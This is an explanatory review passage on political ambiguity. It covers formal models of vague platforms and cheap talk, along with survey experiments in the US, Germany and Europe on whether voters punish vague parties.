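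In *Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multi-Party Competition* (2016), Bräuninger and Giger study a party leader who wants votes but also needs the support of party members who can replace her. Both audiences are risk-averse. The public has no particular expectations and takes the platform at face value, while members have worked with the leader for years and expect her views to be close to theirs.

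Suppose party members expect their leader to stand between -0.8 and -0.4, and she announces a range from -0.5 to +0.1. The public expects a policy of -0.2 on average. The members combine the platform with what they already believed and conclude that she will govern between -0.5 and -0.4, so the two groups cannot both be right on average about what she will do. If she had clearly promised -0.2, the members would have concluded that she had moved away from the party. The wide range loses her some public votes, but she accepts this to keep her job as leader.

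If leaders cared only about votes, all of them would promise exactly the average voter's position. How wide a platform they choose depends on how much they value party support and how far the decisive party member stands from the platform's center. The equations have no simple solution, so Bräuninger and Giger simulated 100 elections, each with 1,000 voters and three, five or seven parties. Platforms farther from the position that would have won the most votes were wider, so leaders of extreme parties were usually the vaguest.

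### Room to respond to new facts

Voters have gained little from vagueness in the models so far, but they can gain if the best policy depends on facts that nobody knows before the election. Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton (2015), in *Electoral Ambiguity and Political Representation*, assume that the winner learns such a fact only after taking office. Suppose the best policy for the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere between -1 and +1, and the voter's loss is the squared distance between that policy and the one chosen. Each candidate promises a set of policies and, if elected, may choose any policy in the set. One candidate is biased to the right and always wants a policy 0.4 higher than the voter does.

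| What the candidate with a bias of 0.4 promises | Voter's average loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0.16 |
| Not to go above 0.6 | 0.12 |

An exact promise of 0 is worse for the voter than either a cap of 0.6 or no limit. The policy then stays the same whatever the winner learns, so a clear promise is risky for the voter, who is risk-averse in the usual sense. A candidate with no limit always enacts a policy that is 0.4 too high, for a loss of 0.4² = 0.16. With a cap of 0.6, she still follows the facts most of the time, and the cap stops her when her bias would take her furthest to the right.

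Kartik and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of distributions, the voter prefers a platform that limits how far the candidate may go in the direction of her bias and leaves the rest open. They give the example of Barack Obama's 2008 pledge that no family making less than $250,000 a year would see a tax increase. The voter wants tighter limits on a more biased candidate, and wants a candidate with a bias of 1 or more to promise exactly 0.

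The candidates write the platforms, however, and a moderate candidate can take advantage of a more extreme opponent. Suppose her bias is 0.4 to the right. If her opponent has an equal bias to the left, competition forces both to offer what the voter wants, and the cap stays at 0.6. If his bias is 0.45, his best offer leaves the voter with a loss of about 0.14. She only has to match this, so she can raise her cap to about 1.04 and still win. If his bias is 0.6, his best offer leaves a loss of 0.22, and she wins without accepting any limit. The voter is still better off than with two candidates who must each name a single policy, but the winner keeps part of the benefit.

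In this model, the vaguer candidate wins because her views are closer to the voter's, and that advantage lets her be vague without losing. Front-runners in real elections may therefore be vaguer than their opponents even if every vague sentence loses them votes.

The model also implies, oddly, that candidates with more opposed preferences can enact more similar policies, which complicates measuring polarization. If two opposing candidates each have a bias of 0.5 and offer what the voter wants, their average policies are 0.25 on either side of 0. If each has a bias of 0.9, their average policies are only 0.09 from 0, because the voter leaves them so little room.

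### Voters who favor the vague candidate

In Callander and Wilson's model, voters have squared losses, but they favor the vague candidate when they compare the two. This assumption is based on Weber's law, a finding in psychology that people notice relative differences more than absolute ones. Candidates one and two units away from a voter look very different to her, while candidates 99 and 100 units away look almost the same. A vague candidate's good outcomes are close to the voter, so they affect her comparison more than the bad ones.

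In this model, the candidates' ideal policies are -1 and +1, and neither knows how voters will rate the candidates' personal qualities. Suppose voters give the comparison half as much weight as their direct judgment. If both candidates had to be clear, they would settle at about -0.35 and +0.35. The right candidate could instead offer an even chance of 0 or 0.71, which has the same average. This raises the median voter's direct loss from 0.125 to 0.25. But, as in the earlier example, she gains 0.17 on average from the comparison and her rival loses 0.17. At half weight, that gap of 0.34 improves her relative position by 0.17, which is more than the extra direct loss of 0.125.

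The left candidate has the same incentive. In equilibrium, each candidate offers an even chance of 0 or a position 0.66 from the center on their own side, and the median voter's direct loss is 0.22 instead of 0.125. The candidates don't gain either, since each still wins half the time and the average policy is still 0. Callander and Wilson find this kind of equilibrium when the weight on the comparison is between 0.41 and 3.96. Below 0.39 both candidates are clear, and at other weights they never settle on fixed platforms.

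The result depends on the candidates caring about policy. If they cared only about winning office, either could copy the other's vague platform and move one of its positions slightly closer to the median voter. That candidate would win more than half the time, so no vague platform could last.

Jensen (2007), in *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, keeps the usual assumption that voters are risk-averse but changes the odds they assign to each policy. Psychologists use the term projection for people's tendency to assume that someone they like agrees with them. In Jensen's model, a voter who likes a candidate for reasons unrelated to policy expects him to choose a policy from the part of his announced range closest to her ideal. A voter who dislikes him expects a policy from the part farthest from hers. Neither expects a policy outside the range, so a candidate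 who names a single point leaves no room for projection.

Suppose a rival promises 0 and the liked candidate announces a range from -0.1 to +0.1. A voter at -1 who likes him puts a probability of 0.2 on -0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over the range. Her expected squared loss is 0.965, compared with 1 from the rival. A voter at +1 who likes him puts the extra probability on +0.1 and also prefers him. The narrow range adds hardly any risk, and the policy each of these voters expects moves 0.02 toward her. Jensen proves that a candidate whom most voters like can always use a narrow enough range to beat a rival fixed at the median, however risk-averse the voters are and however weak the projection. If nobody dislikes him, a small group of admirers is enough, because he can shift the range slightly to one side so that neutral voters on that side also prefer it.

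But the rival can respond by promising exactly 0.02, the average policy that voters on the right expect from the liked candidate in the example. This offers them the same average without the risk, so she gets at least a tie. With squared losses, a candidate whom everyone likes can withstand every such reply only if his supporters give their favorite policy in the range a probability of more than 0.43. If they only consider the nearer half of the range more likely, they must give that half a probability of more than 0.88. When projection is weaker than this, no equilibrium exists, even if everyone likes one candidate and dislikes the other.

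It is unclear how much voters project. Jensen cites a review by Krosnick (2002), which points out that people who place a liked candidate close to themselves in surveys may like him because they agree with him, or he may have persuaded them. Studies that followed the same people over time to separate these explanations from projection found no compelling evidence of it. However, Tomz and Van Houweling later reported in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009) that voters interpret vague statements by their own party's candidates optimistically.

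## Do voters punish vague candidates?

Several of the models assume that voters dislike vagueness at least a little. For decades, election surveys gave conflicting answers on whether they do, which Tomz and Van Houweling list. Bartels (1986) found that voters in the 1980 American presidential election disliked being unsure of the candidates' positions. Campbell (1983) found no clear effect on the elections from 1968 to 1980, and Berinsky and Lewis (2007) concluded that most American voters neither punish nor reward uncertainty. Morgenstern and Zechmeister (2001) found that many Mexican voters were willing to gamble on an untested opposition party.

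Surveys are a poor tool for this question. They measure how unsure voters are, not how vague the candidates were. Candidates also avoid being vague in front of audiences that would punish it, so the punishment rarely shows up in the data. And voters learn more about candidates they already like, which makes clarity look more popular than it is. An experimenter can avoid these problems by randomly choosing which candidate is vague.

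### A point against a range

In August 2007, Tomz and Van Houweling asked 1,001 American adults where they stood on government services, using a seven-step scale from a large increase to a large decrease. Each respondent then chose between two candidates. One candidate named a single step, such as a medium decrease, and the other covered three steps, for example by saying that the government should increase services without saying how much. Half the respondents saw candidates labeled with letters, and the rest saw a Democrat and a Republican.

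Distance from the candidates mattered most. Without party labels, 4 percent chose the vague candidate when the middle of her range was at least four steps farther from them than the precise candidate's position, and 94 percent chose her when it was at least four steps closer. Averaged over all arrangements, 50 percent chose her, with or without party labels.

Ties are more informative, because neither candidate is closer to the respondent. For example, a respondent may want services to stay as they are while a precise candidate promises a medium decrease. The vague candidate can tie by promising an increase of unstated size, which puts the respondent midway between the two candidates, or a decrease of unstated size, which has the same center as the precise promise. Tiemann later tested both kinds of tie on German voters.

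| Share choosing the vague option | US, no party labels | US, party labels | Germany, no party labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter midway between the two | 64% | 62% | 50% |
| Both centered on the same position | 32% | 50% | 51% |
| All arrangements | 50% | 50% | 49.5% |

Expected utility cannot explain the first column. In both ties, the precise candidate is two steps from the respondent, and the vague one may turn out to be one, two or three steps away. With squared losses, the expected loss is 4 from the precise candidate and (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, from the vague one, so a risk-averse respondent should choose the precise candidate both times. A risk-loving respondent should choose the vague one both times. Callander and Wilson's comparison effect also depends only on distances, so it doesn't distinguish the two ties either. Partly different people saw the two ties, since only respondents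 away from the ends of the scale could stand midway between the candidates, but that is unlikely to account for a 32-point gap.

Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that the second tie made vagueness look like a fault. Because vagueness was the only difference between the two unlabeled candidates, respondents may have taken its mention as criticism or as a sign of bad character. But some voters seem to like vagueness for its own sake. When both unlabeled candidates were centered exactly on the respondent's own position, 25 percent still chose the vague one, who could only turn out to be equally close or farther away. That is higher than the 15.5 percent rate of mistaken choices estimated in Tomz and Van Houweling's earlier research. They suggest that some people take a broad position as a sign of flexibility.

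They also showed the same people matching contests, one with two precise candidates and one in which a range replaced one candidate's position. Without party labels, vagueness attracted 39 people and repelled 35 in 482 comparisons, a net gain of 0.8 percentage points. With labels, the gain was 2.1 points. Neither gain is clearly different from zero. The unlabeled comparisons leave out the arrangement in which vagueness did worst, where the range was centered on the opponent's position, because the two precise candidates would have been identical.

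Respondents who said they preferred to avoid risks were about 9 points less likely to choose a vague candidate without a party label. So were respondents who were extremely sure of their own position, although that estimate is less certain. With party labels, both effects shrank to about 5 points and were no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Party loyalty and favorable guesses

Tomz and Van Houweling asked respondents to guess which of the three steps a vague candidate would take. Independents guessed without noticeable bias. Democrats and Republicans placed a vague candidate of their own party 0.32 steps closer to themselves than the middle of the range. They placed a vague candidate of the other party 0.11 steps farther away, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Jensen's model assumes both biases, but only the favorable one, which helps vague candidates, has clear support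 here.

The effect on votes is in the same direction but rests on very few people. Of 114 respondents who saw their own party's candidate become vague, 14 had chosen the other party's candidate when both were precise. Seven of those 14 switched to their own party's candidate, and one of the other 100 switched away. Among 136 respondents who saw the opposing party's candidate become vague, four switched to that candidate and four switched away.

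The ranges were realistic for American politics. Tomz and Van Houweling coded 429 statements about tax levels from debates in the 2008 presidential campaign. About 48 percent were specific, and 41 percent gave a direction without an amount, as the vague candidates in the experiment did. Only 1 percent left open whether the tax would rise, fall or stay the same. The results may not apply to a candidate who gives no direction.

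In February 2021, Tiemann ran experiments in which 1,593 German voters chose between two parties, A and B, on an eleven-point left-right scale. When a bar covering three points represented one of the parties, 50.5 percent chose the precise party and 49.5 percent the vague one. About 84 percent chose the closer party, the same share as when both parties were precise. Among the 793 people who saw the same two positions with and without the bar, about 7 percent switched away from the party that had become vague and 8 percent switched to it.

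The German results replicate the even split overall but not the large swings in the American ties. One possible reason is that a bar on an abstract left-right scale gives respondents little to interpret, whereas a candidate who wants to cut health and education spending but won't say by how much may arouse suspicion.

### When voters learn why a party is vague

In Tiemann's last experiment, four groups of about 400 people read descriptions of the parties instead of looking at a diagram. One party was always clear and moderate, and was randomly placed at 4 (left-liberal) or 8 (center-right). The other party was on the opposite side, and its description varied between the groups.

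In the first group, the second party was equally clear, and 60.5 percent chose the left-liberal party, whichever of the two it was. In the second group, the second party was described as having campaign messages and proposals that placed it at one of three neighboring points, for example 3, 4 or 5, and 40.2 percent chose it. In the third group, the party's leaders had avoided taking positions on the main campaign issues and had not said what they would do in office. Only 25.1 percent chose it. In the fourth group, rival camps within the party had agreed on a truce, and nobody knew which would prevail after the election. Tiemann reports that 70.8 percent chose the clear party and 28.2 percent the divided one, although 100 minus 70.8 is 29.2.

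Tiemann treats the second group's result as further evidence of indifference because it resembles the 60 to 40 split in the first group, but the first group's 60.5 percent is the left-liberal party's share, while the second group's 59.8 percent is the clear party's share. The clear party was on the left for some respondents and on the right for others, so the sample's preference for the left should roughly cancel out, and indifference would give a split close to 50 to 50. Describing a range in words therefore probably lowered the vague party's share by about ten points, while drawing the same kind of range as a bar did not lower it.

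The evasive and divided parties lost much more. Unlike the bar, their descriptions leave the limits of the party's position open, which is Tiemann's difference between uncertainty and risk. They also give a cause for the vagueness, such as leaders who avoid the question or factions that cannot agree. Respondents may have reacted to the cause and hardly at all to the missing limits.

In Tiemann's statistical model, respondents gave policy distance as much weight for the evasive and divided parties as for the others, but found those parties less appealing by a fixed amount. Such a party had to be about two points closer to the voter on the eleven-point scale to be as appealing as a clear rival. If respondents had only been worried about getting a bad policy, distance might have affected their choices differently. Tiemann concludes that they were judging the parties' integrity or competence,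 but says that the design cannot separate this from the effect of not knowing the policy. An experiment could separate the two by giving an equally vague party an innocent reason for its vagueness, such as an unfinished budget report.

The result for Tiemann's evasive party also bears on Page's advice to say little about divisive issues. Page's candidate talks instead about goals that everyone shares, whereas Tiemann's party offered nothing in place of the positions it avoided. It lost by three to one, as one would expect from Basu and Knowles's model.

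### Different kinds of unclear statement

Tiemann's respondents read about parties as an observer would describe them. Nasr (2023), in *Varieties of Ambiguity*, tested the parties' own statements instead, with about 22,000 respondents in 14 European countries. Each respondent compared a party that was clear about European integration with one that was unclear. The unclear party used one of four tactics: it spoke in generalities, took contradictory positions, changed its position over time, or attacked its rivals without stating a position of its own.

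Nasr's real-life example is the British Labour Party, which promised a "sensible deal" on Brexit without explaining it, and offered voters both remaining in the European Union and leaving it. In the experiments, generalities and contradictory positions did better than changes of position or attacks. Nasr's explanation is that changes of position and attacks damage a party's general reputation.

The effect of vagueness also depended on other parties' positions. It helped when no party offered the policy the respondent wanted and backfired when a competitor clearly did. Nearly every model predicts this, whatever it assumes about risk. A voter at -1 cannot do better than a candidate who promises -1, but if the only clear candidate promises +1, a vague candidate with even a small chance of choosing something else is better.

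Voters on the two sides of an issue should therefore react to the same vague statement in opposite ways. *Do voters prefer clear party positions over ambiguous ones* (2023), a Belgian survey experiment, found this pattern on nuclear power, social housing and the economy. Vaguer positions lowered a party's ratings among respondents who agreed with it and protected its ratings among those who disagreed. Inconsistent positions lowered its ratings in general. In a later stage of the experiment, the parties were in office and had to make a decision. Their ratings then fell, and earlier vagueness softened the fall only somewhat.

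Lehrer and Jäger, by contrast, found in *Party Policy Ambiguity* that clear positions win more votes than ambiguous ones. Their experiments covered conflicting messages, vague language and avoided topics, and the size of the difference depended on the type of ambiguity. According to *Ambiguity of political parties*, a University of Mannheim description of Lehrer's research, voters tend to notice contradictions and silence but often miss empty phrases such as "We need to address the issue." Voters won't punish a party for vagueness they don't notice, but equilibrium models rule out such mistakes.

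### Which assumptions of the models hold up

Every experiment that measured distance supports the assumption that voters prefer the closer candidate. The evidence for general risk aversion is weaker. Voters who see a clearly marked range behave, on average, as if they were risk-neutral, so vagueness neither wins their votes, as Downs hoped, nor loses them, as most later models assume. The German ties do not support Shepsle's condition for a winning vague challenger, a majority of risk-loving voters near the center, and the American ones give it only mixed support.

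These ranges were narrow, however, unlike Zeckhauser's coin toss between football and ballet. With squared losses, a three-step range adds only about 0.67 to a voter's expected loss. On the same seven-step scale, an even chance of the two extremes would give a voter in the center an expected loss of 9, compared with 0 from a clear promise of the center. Neither Tomz and Van Houweling nor Tiemann tested a candidate who might adopt either of two opposite policies. Even the camps in Tiemann's divided party were on the same side of the spectrum. Indifference to a narrow range is therefore weak evidence that voters would accept a gamble between opposite policies.

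Partisans expect their own candidates to agree with them, so the common assumption that all voters read a vague statement alike fails among them. Another common assumption is that voters care only about which policies a statement leaves open. In Aragonès and Neeman's model they do, so a wide platform loses the same number of votes whatever the candidate's motive. Tiemann's evasive party suggests that voters also consider why a party is vague, and that the reason can matter more than how wide a range of policies it leaves open. Models in which vagueness is evidence about the speaker, such as Tolvanen's, can allow for this.

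Campaigns argue over why a candidate is being vague. In the 1984 Democratic primaries, Walter Mondale countered Gary Hart's vagueness by asking "Where's the beef?" Tomz and Van Houweling contrast this with Hillary Clinton, who refused before the 2008 election to commit to a position on the payroll tax, explaining that she would not start negotiating until there was a bipartisan process. Their experiments used neutral wording and gave opponents no chance to reply, so they probably measure how voters respond to vagueness when nobody attacks it.

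### Do parties blur their positions on purpose?

Even if voters tolerate vagueness, parties may not use it deliberately. In Bräuninger and Giger's model, party leaders are vaguest where members and the general public want different things. Their paper, *Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multi-Party Competition*, tests this prediction with 321 party platforms from 59 elections in 14 Western European democracies.

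Each word's score depends on how often it occurred in the left-wing and right-wing manifestos of around 2002, whose positions earlier researchers had estimated. A manifesto's position is the average score of its words, and its ambiguity is the spread of those scores. A manifesto that mixes typically left-wing words with typically right-wing ones therefore counts as ambiguous.

Manifestos did take positions between those of a party's supporters and the public. For each additional point between supporters and the average voter, the manifesto was only about 0.32 points farther from that voter. Ambiguity was lowest near the center and rose toward both ends, as the model predicts. Random texts made from the same words didn't reproduce this pattern. The effect is small, though. For parties at the 25th and 75th percentiles of position, moving one point outward on the ten-point scale raised the spread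 by roughly 3 percent.

The measure also captures only one kind of ambiguity. A party that promised an exact rise in pensions and an exact cut in business taxes would count as ambiguous, while one that filled pages with empty phrases in a single political vocabulary would not. Bräuninger and Giger acknowledge that manifestos don't show when a party stays silent on an issue or sends private messages to particular groups. They also had to substitute survey respondents who intended to vote for a party for its active members.

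Above all, word counts cannot show whether a party is ambiguous on purpose. A manifesto might be mixed because leaders want to please two audiences, because rival factions each wrote a chapter, or because the party's members sincerely hold left-wing views on some issues and right-wing views on others. Bräuninger and Giger also cite a finding by Ezrow, Homola and Tavits (2014) that voters find extreme parties easier to place than centrist ones. If so, the parties with the most mixed manifestos don't seem vague to the public. In *STRATCOM*, Fieremans, Erzeel and Lefevere note that rival accounts of party ambiguity all assume it is deliberate, and they examine whether it was strategic or haphazard in the Belgian campaigns of 2019 and 2024.

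A more direct test would look for unclear messages where politicians address mixed audiences. Sharma and Bhatt (2026), in *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences*, examined 5,000 social media posts by American members of Congress from 2013 and 2014. Human coders had judged each post's purpose, whether it was partisan, and whether it addressed a national audience or the politician's own district. Agreement exceeded 99 percent on all three questions. On posts about district matters, agreement about the audience was 1.79 percentage points lower than on posts attacking opponents, but agreement on the other two questions did not differ significantly. Sharma and Bhatt consider this consistent with politicians stating their message clearly while leaving unclear whom they are addressing.

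The evidence is thin. Only 159 of the 5,000 posts had more than one usable judgment, and the rest count as perfect agreement by default. The result for district matters rests on 152 posts, and its size implies that coders disagreed about the audience of roughly seven of them. The measure also captures uncertainty about whom a post addresses, whereas the election models concern what a candidate promises. Sharma and Bhatt accept that the coders may have lacked local knowledge, and someone who doesn't recognize a town's name may well be unsure whether a post about it is meant for its residents.

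## When do a speaker's words carry no information?

Suppose a finance minister knows how large next year's budget shortfall will be, and a parliament that doesn't know must decide how much to raise taxes. The shortfall is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 on some scale. The minister promises nothing in her report on the budget, and nobody can check it before the vote, so it is cheap talk about a state of the world.

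If parliament ignores her, it plans for the average shortfall of 0.5 whatever she says, so she has no reason to make her words informative. This is a pooling, or babbling, equilibrium, as in Sally's case. Every cheap-talk game has one, even when the two sides agree completely, because the argument doesn't depend on what they want.

In some games, babbling is the only equilibrium. Two poker players have directly opposed interests, so anything useful one learned from the other's words would cost the other money. The firm would also learn nothing from Sally about her ability if she wanted the demanding job regardless of it. If the minister and parliament want slightly different tax rises, their interests are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed.

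### Why parliament cannot trust exact figures

In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) use a version of Crawford and Sobel's model that fits this case. The speaker knows the state θ and wants the action θ. The audience wants θ + b, where b is its bias, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual action and the one it wants. If b is 0.1, parliament always wants a tax rise 0.1 larger than the minister does.

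Suppose parliament takes exact figures at face value. If the shortfall is 0.5, an honest report leads to a tax rise of 0.6. The minister wants a rise of 0.5, so she reports 0.4. If parliament expects this and adds 0.1 to every figure, she subtracts 0.2. However much parliament adds, she has reason to subtract 0.1 more, so exact figures cannot keep a stable meaning.

She can do better with two words, "low" and "high". Suppose parliament thinks the dividing line is 0.5. It then answers "low" with 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 and "high" with 0.85. If the shortfall is 0.55, the minister says "low" because 0.35 is 0.2 away and 0.85 is 0.3 away. She does the same for any shortfall up to 0.6, the midpoint between the two tax rises. Parliament must move the line to 0.6, but this changes the average shortfall for each word and shifts the midpoint to 0.65, then to 0.675, and so on.

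The cutoff between "low" and "high" settles at 0.7. Parliament now answers "low" with 0.45 and "high" with 0.95, so a minister with a shortfall of exactly 0.7 is 0.25 away from both. She prefers to say "low" if the shortfall is below 0.7 and "high" if it is above, so she tells the truth and parliament can believe her. She would still like to understate the figure a little, but saying "low" when it is high would understate it by too much.

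### How many messages the bias allows

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose a cutoff c separates a range of states from p to c and another from c to q. The audience answers the lower range with (p + c)/2 + b and the upper one with (c + q)/2 + b. A speaker whose state is exactly c must be indifferent between these answers, so c must lie halfway between them:

c = (p + 2c + q)/4 + b

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

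q − c = (c − p) − 4b

Each range is 4b shorter than the one below it. With a bias of b = 0.1 and two messages, the lengths are 0.7 and 0.3. If b is negative, each range is longer than the one below it by the same amount.

Suppose there are N ranges and the first has length w. The lengths must add up to 1, so w = 1/N + 2b(N − 1). The last range is shorter than the first by 4b(N − 1), which leaves it with a length of 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This must be positive, so N messages are possible only if

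2bN(N − 1) < 1

For two messages, the condition is b < 1/4. At a bias of 1/4 or more, nothing the speaker says can inform the audience.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Audience's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26, 0.49, 0.67, 0.81, 0.91, 0.98 | 0.003 |

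Goltsman and Pavlov note that telling the exact truth is an equilibrium when the bias is zero, and that any other bias limits the speaker to a finite number of ranges. The minister is tempted to understate the shortfall, so the ranges are narrowest at the top of the scale, and parliament can take a high figure more literally than a low one.

The minister's temptation to misstate the figure also hurts her. Her average loss is the audience's loss plus b², or about 0.041 when her bias b is 0.1. If a law forced her to publish the exact figure, parliament would always overshoot her wishes by 0.1, and her loss would be 0.01. She would therefore favor such a law before learning the shortfall.

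Accidental errors in messages can also raise welfare. *Noisy talk* finds that, with a uniform state and squared losses, a small enough chance of error can do so at almost every level of bias.

### Candidates who copy each other

A candidate's intentions are also private information. Aragones and Postlewaite cite Harrington for the result that all candidates make the same announcement, since any of them can copy a winning one. But Harrington (1992), in *The Revelation of Information Through the Electoral Process*, also proves that an equilibrium exists in which candidates reveal their true intentions. According to Kartik and Van Weelden (2017), in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, this requires that candidates prefer to hold office when the public supports their favorite policy. Candidates who mostly want the office itself do not meet this condition.

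In a simplified example, two candidates each favor a left or a right policy with equal probability, and neither knows which one the median voter wants. Voters elect whoever announces the policy they want and toss a coin if both announce the same one. For a left candidate, winning is worth 2 if the public wants the left policy, because she can enact it, and 1 if the public wants the right policy, because public resistance will stop her from enacting the left one. Losing is worth 0.

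Suppose she thinks the public wants the left policy with probability 0.4. If she tells the truth, she wins with probability ¾ when the public agrees with her and ¼ when it doesn't. Office is worth 2 to her in the first case and 1 in the second, so her expected payoff is 0.4 × ¾ × 2 + 0.6 × ¼ × 1 = 0.75. If she pretends to favor the right policy, the two probabilities are swapped and her expected payoff is 0.65. Lying would raise her overall chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.55, but she would win more often only when the public opposes the policy she wants, which is when office is worth less to her. She would lie if office were worth 1 in both cases.

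In this example, both kinds of candidate tell the truth as long as the probability that the public wants the left policy is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the losing candidate has another career worth 0.5 to her, this range widens to between 1/4 and 3/4. This agrees with Harrington's findings that campaign messages are more likely to be informative when the office is less powerful, when candidates have better opportunities outside it, and when they think the median voter's possible preferences are about equally likely.

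When no policy is a Condorcet winner, no single announcement beats all the others, so candidates have no one announcement to copy. Kartik and Van Weelden describe this as roughly the reason why candidates can convey some information in *Partially Revealing Campaign Promises* (2017). Candidates in that model promise their favorite policy together with others, so voters receive a coarse message about their aims. Schnakenberg's *Directional cheap talk in electoral campaigns* shows that when policy has several dimensions, cheap talk can reveal the direction in which a candidate's views differ from the center. For example, a candidate might credibly convey that she is to the left on taxes and to the right on immigration.

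Kartik and Van Weelden give candidates a different reason to admit an unpopular view. In their model, the winner learns after the election which policy suits the circumstances, but she also wants to look as if she shares the voters' values. A politician whose values are in doubt may choose the policy that looks loyal even when the facts favor the other one. Suppose this makes her wrong 40 percent of the time, while a politician who openly disagrees with voters has no need to look loyal and is wrong 25 percent of the time. Voters then prefer the politician who openly disagrees. Kartik and Van Weelden suggest that voters may have been better served on China by Richard Nixon, a known anti-communist, than by a more moderate president afraid of looking soft on communism.

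In the resulting equilibrium, candidates who share the voters' values always say so. The others sometimes claim to share them and sometimes admit they don't, and voters are indifferent between an admitted opponent and a candidate who claims to agree. For this result, Kartik and Van Weelden require, among other conditions, that politicians care a great deal about their reputation compared with policy. The information can even harm voters when few candidates share their values. A claim to share them then leaves voters less sure that the candidate is an opponent, and she distorts her policies more to protect the reputation she has gained.

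### Penalties, records and evidence

In *A Model of Electoral Competition with Incomplete Information*, Banks (1990) assumes that the penalty for a broken promise grows with the gap between the winner's announced and true policies.

Suppose each of two candidates is equally likely to be a moderate or an extremist, voters prefer moderates, and office is worth 1. An extremist who wins by posing as a moderate loses c of that value. If her opponent is honest, an honest extremist wins with probability ¼, because she must face another extremist and then win a coin toss. If she poses as a moderate, she wins with probability ¾ but keeps only 1 − c. She stays honest if c is at least 2/3. If c is lower, extremists claim to be moderates, and voters learn nothing from the claim.

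Copying the center is most costly for the candidates farthest from it, because the cost grows with the gap. In the intermediate case, voters get only partial information. In *Campaign promises as an imperfect signal*, Asako (2015) finds an equilibrium in which an extreme candidate imitates a moderate one with some probability, provided voters already think a candidate is likely to be extreme.

It is less clear why breaking a promise would hurt a politician. One common answer is that voters refuse to re-elect politicians who break their promises. Aragones and Postlewaite doubt that voters would follow through, since they have no reason to if the opponent would be even worse in office. Voters also often can't tell whether a politician has broken her word. An American president can't spend more on schools without Congress, so a candidate can promise only to do everything possible, and nobody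 outside the negotiations knows how hard she tried.

Their own solution drops penalties and relies on differences between candidates. Voters may react more strongly to a statement on gay marriage from Bill Clinton than to the same statement from Bob Dole, his Republican opponent in 1996. A candidate can also choose a running mate from a minority group, or win the endorsement of abortion-rights groups that voters expect to know her views. These acts don't prove what she will do, but they limit the beliefs each candidate can create in voters. The minimum probabilities in the capital-city example represent this limit.

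Limits on what candidates can make voters believe explain why campaigns can be informative without binding promises, but Aragones and Postlewaite assume these limits. They do not model how voters form beliefs from a voting record or an endorsement, and they leave that to later work. If a candidate could persuade voters that she will almost certainly choose one policy while she intends another, they would call it deception rather than ambiguity.

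### Which equilibrium to expect

Babbling, in which the speaker's words carry no information, is always an equilibrium, even in models that also allow informative talk. With a bias of 0.1, the minister and parliament could settle on informative messages of "low" and "high" or on meaningless speeches. Goltsman and Pavlov point out that if an equilibrium with N ranges exists, so does one with every smaller number of ranges.

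Crawford and Sobel give a reason to expect the most informative equilibrium. Under certain assumptions, both sides prefer it before the speaker learns the state. With two messages, parliament's average loss is 0.031 instead of 0.083, and the minister's is 0.041 instead of 0.093. But if she learns that the shortfall is between about 0.53 and 0.78, she would be better off if her words meant nothing. At a shortfall of 0.6, for example, her ideal tax rise is 0.6. Parliament sets that rise without any information, but sets 0.45 if she says "low". The argument is therefore strongest when the two sides settle the meaning of words in advance, as in a report that comes out every year.

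Economists have other tests for choosing among equilibria, but most of them depend on what an audience should infer from an unexpected message. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, explains why these tests fail here. A babbling speaker may pick her words at random, so she sends each possible message some of the time and none is unexpected.

Zeng revisits three small games that Joseph Farrell published in 1993. The speaker is one of two types, A or B, and the audience wants to know which. The table shows the speaker's payoffs.

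| Game | Type | Audience identifies the type | Audience mistakes it for the other | Audience learns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I will tell you | A or B | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| I won't tell you | A or B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| I can't tell you | A | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| | B | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first two games, both honesty and babbling are equilibria. Honesty is the natural prediction in the first game because both types gain from it, and babbling is the natural prediction in the second because both types lose from honesty. In the third game, type A would like to identify herself, but type B would make the same claim, since she gets 1 when the audience takes her for A and 0 when it recognizes her. Babbling is therefore the only equilibrium, even though A has true and useful information to share.

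Zeng's criterion compares equilibria by checking which types of speaker would abandon one for another, and whether the rest would then follow. It picks the natural prediction in all three games, but it cannot single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model. A test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) can do so under certain conditions. An equilibrium fails their test if the speaker in the most extreme state would rather identify herself. If the shortfall is 1 and words mean nothing, the minister gets a tax rise of 0.6, which is 0.4 too low for her. If she could prove her figure, she would get 1.1, which is only 0.1 too high, so babbling fails the test. With two messages she gets 0.95, which she prefers to 1.1. Zeng notes that it is unclear how to extend this test to games without a natural lowest or highest type, and that no known criterion handles every standard model.

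Babbling is a poor default prediction when a speaker and an audience share a language and most of their interests. It is a reasonable one when every type of speaker prefers concealment, or when a type that the audience would avoid can copy the others without penalty.

### Vague, empty and silent

The precision of a message's wording is a poor guide to how much an audience learns from it. The vague message "high" leaves open every shortfall between 0.7 and 1, yet it moves the tax rise from 0.6 to 0.95. But if every candidate promises to cut income tax by exactly 2.5 percentage points, because the promise wins votes and can be broken without penalty, voters learn nothing from it.

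The meaning of silence depends on what else the speaker could have done. In cheap talk, silence is one more signal, and convention determines what it means. If the minister spoke only when the shortfall was above 0.7, parliament would read her silence as "low".

The situation is different when the speaker has evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from an older family of models, begun by Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the minister can publish the accounts or keep them secret, but cannot falsify them. If she always kept them secret, parliament would set a tax rise of 0.6. If she published them, the tax rise would always be 0.1 away from what she wants. She would therefore keep them secret only if 0.6 were closer to what she wants, which is when the shortfall is between 0.5 and 0.7.

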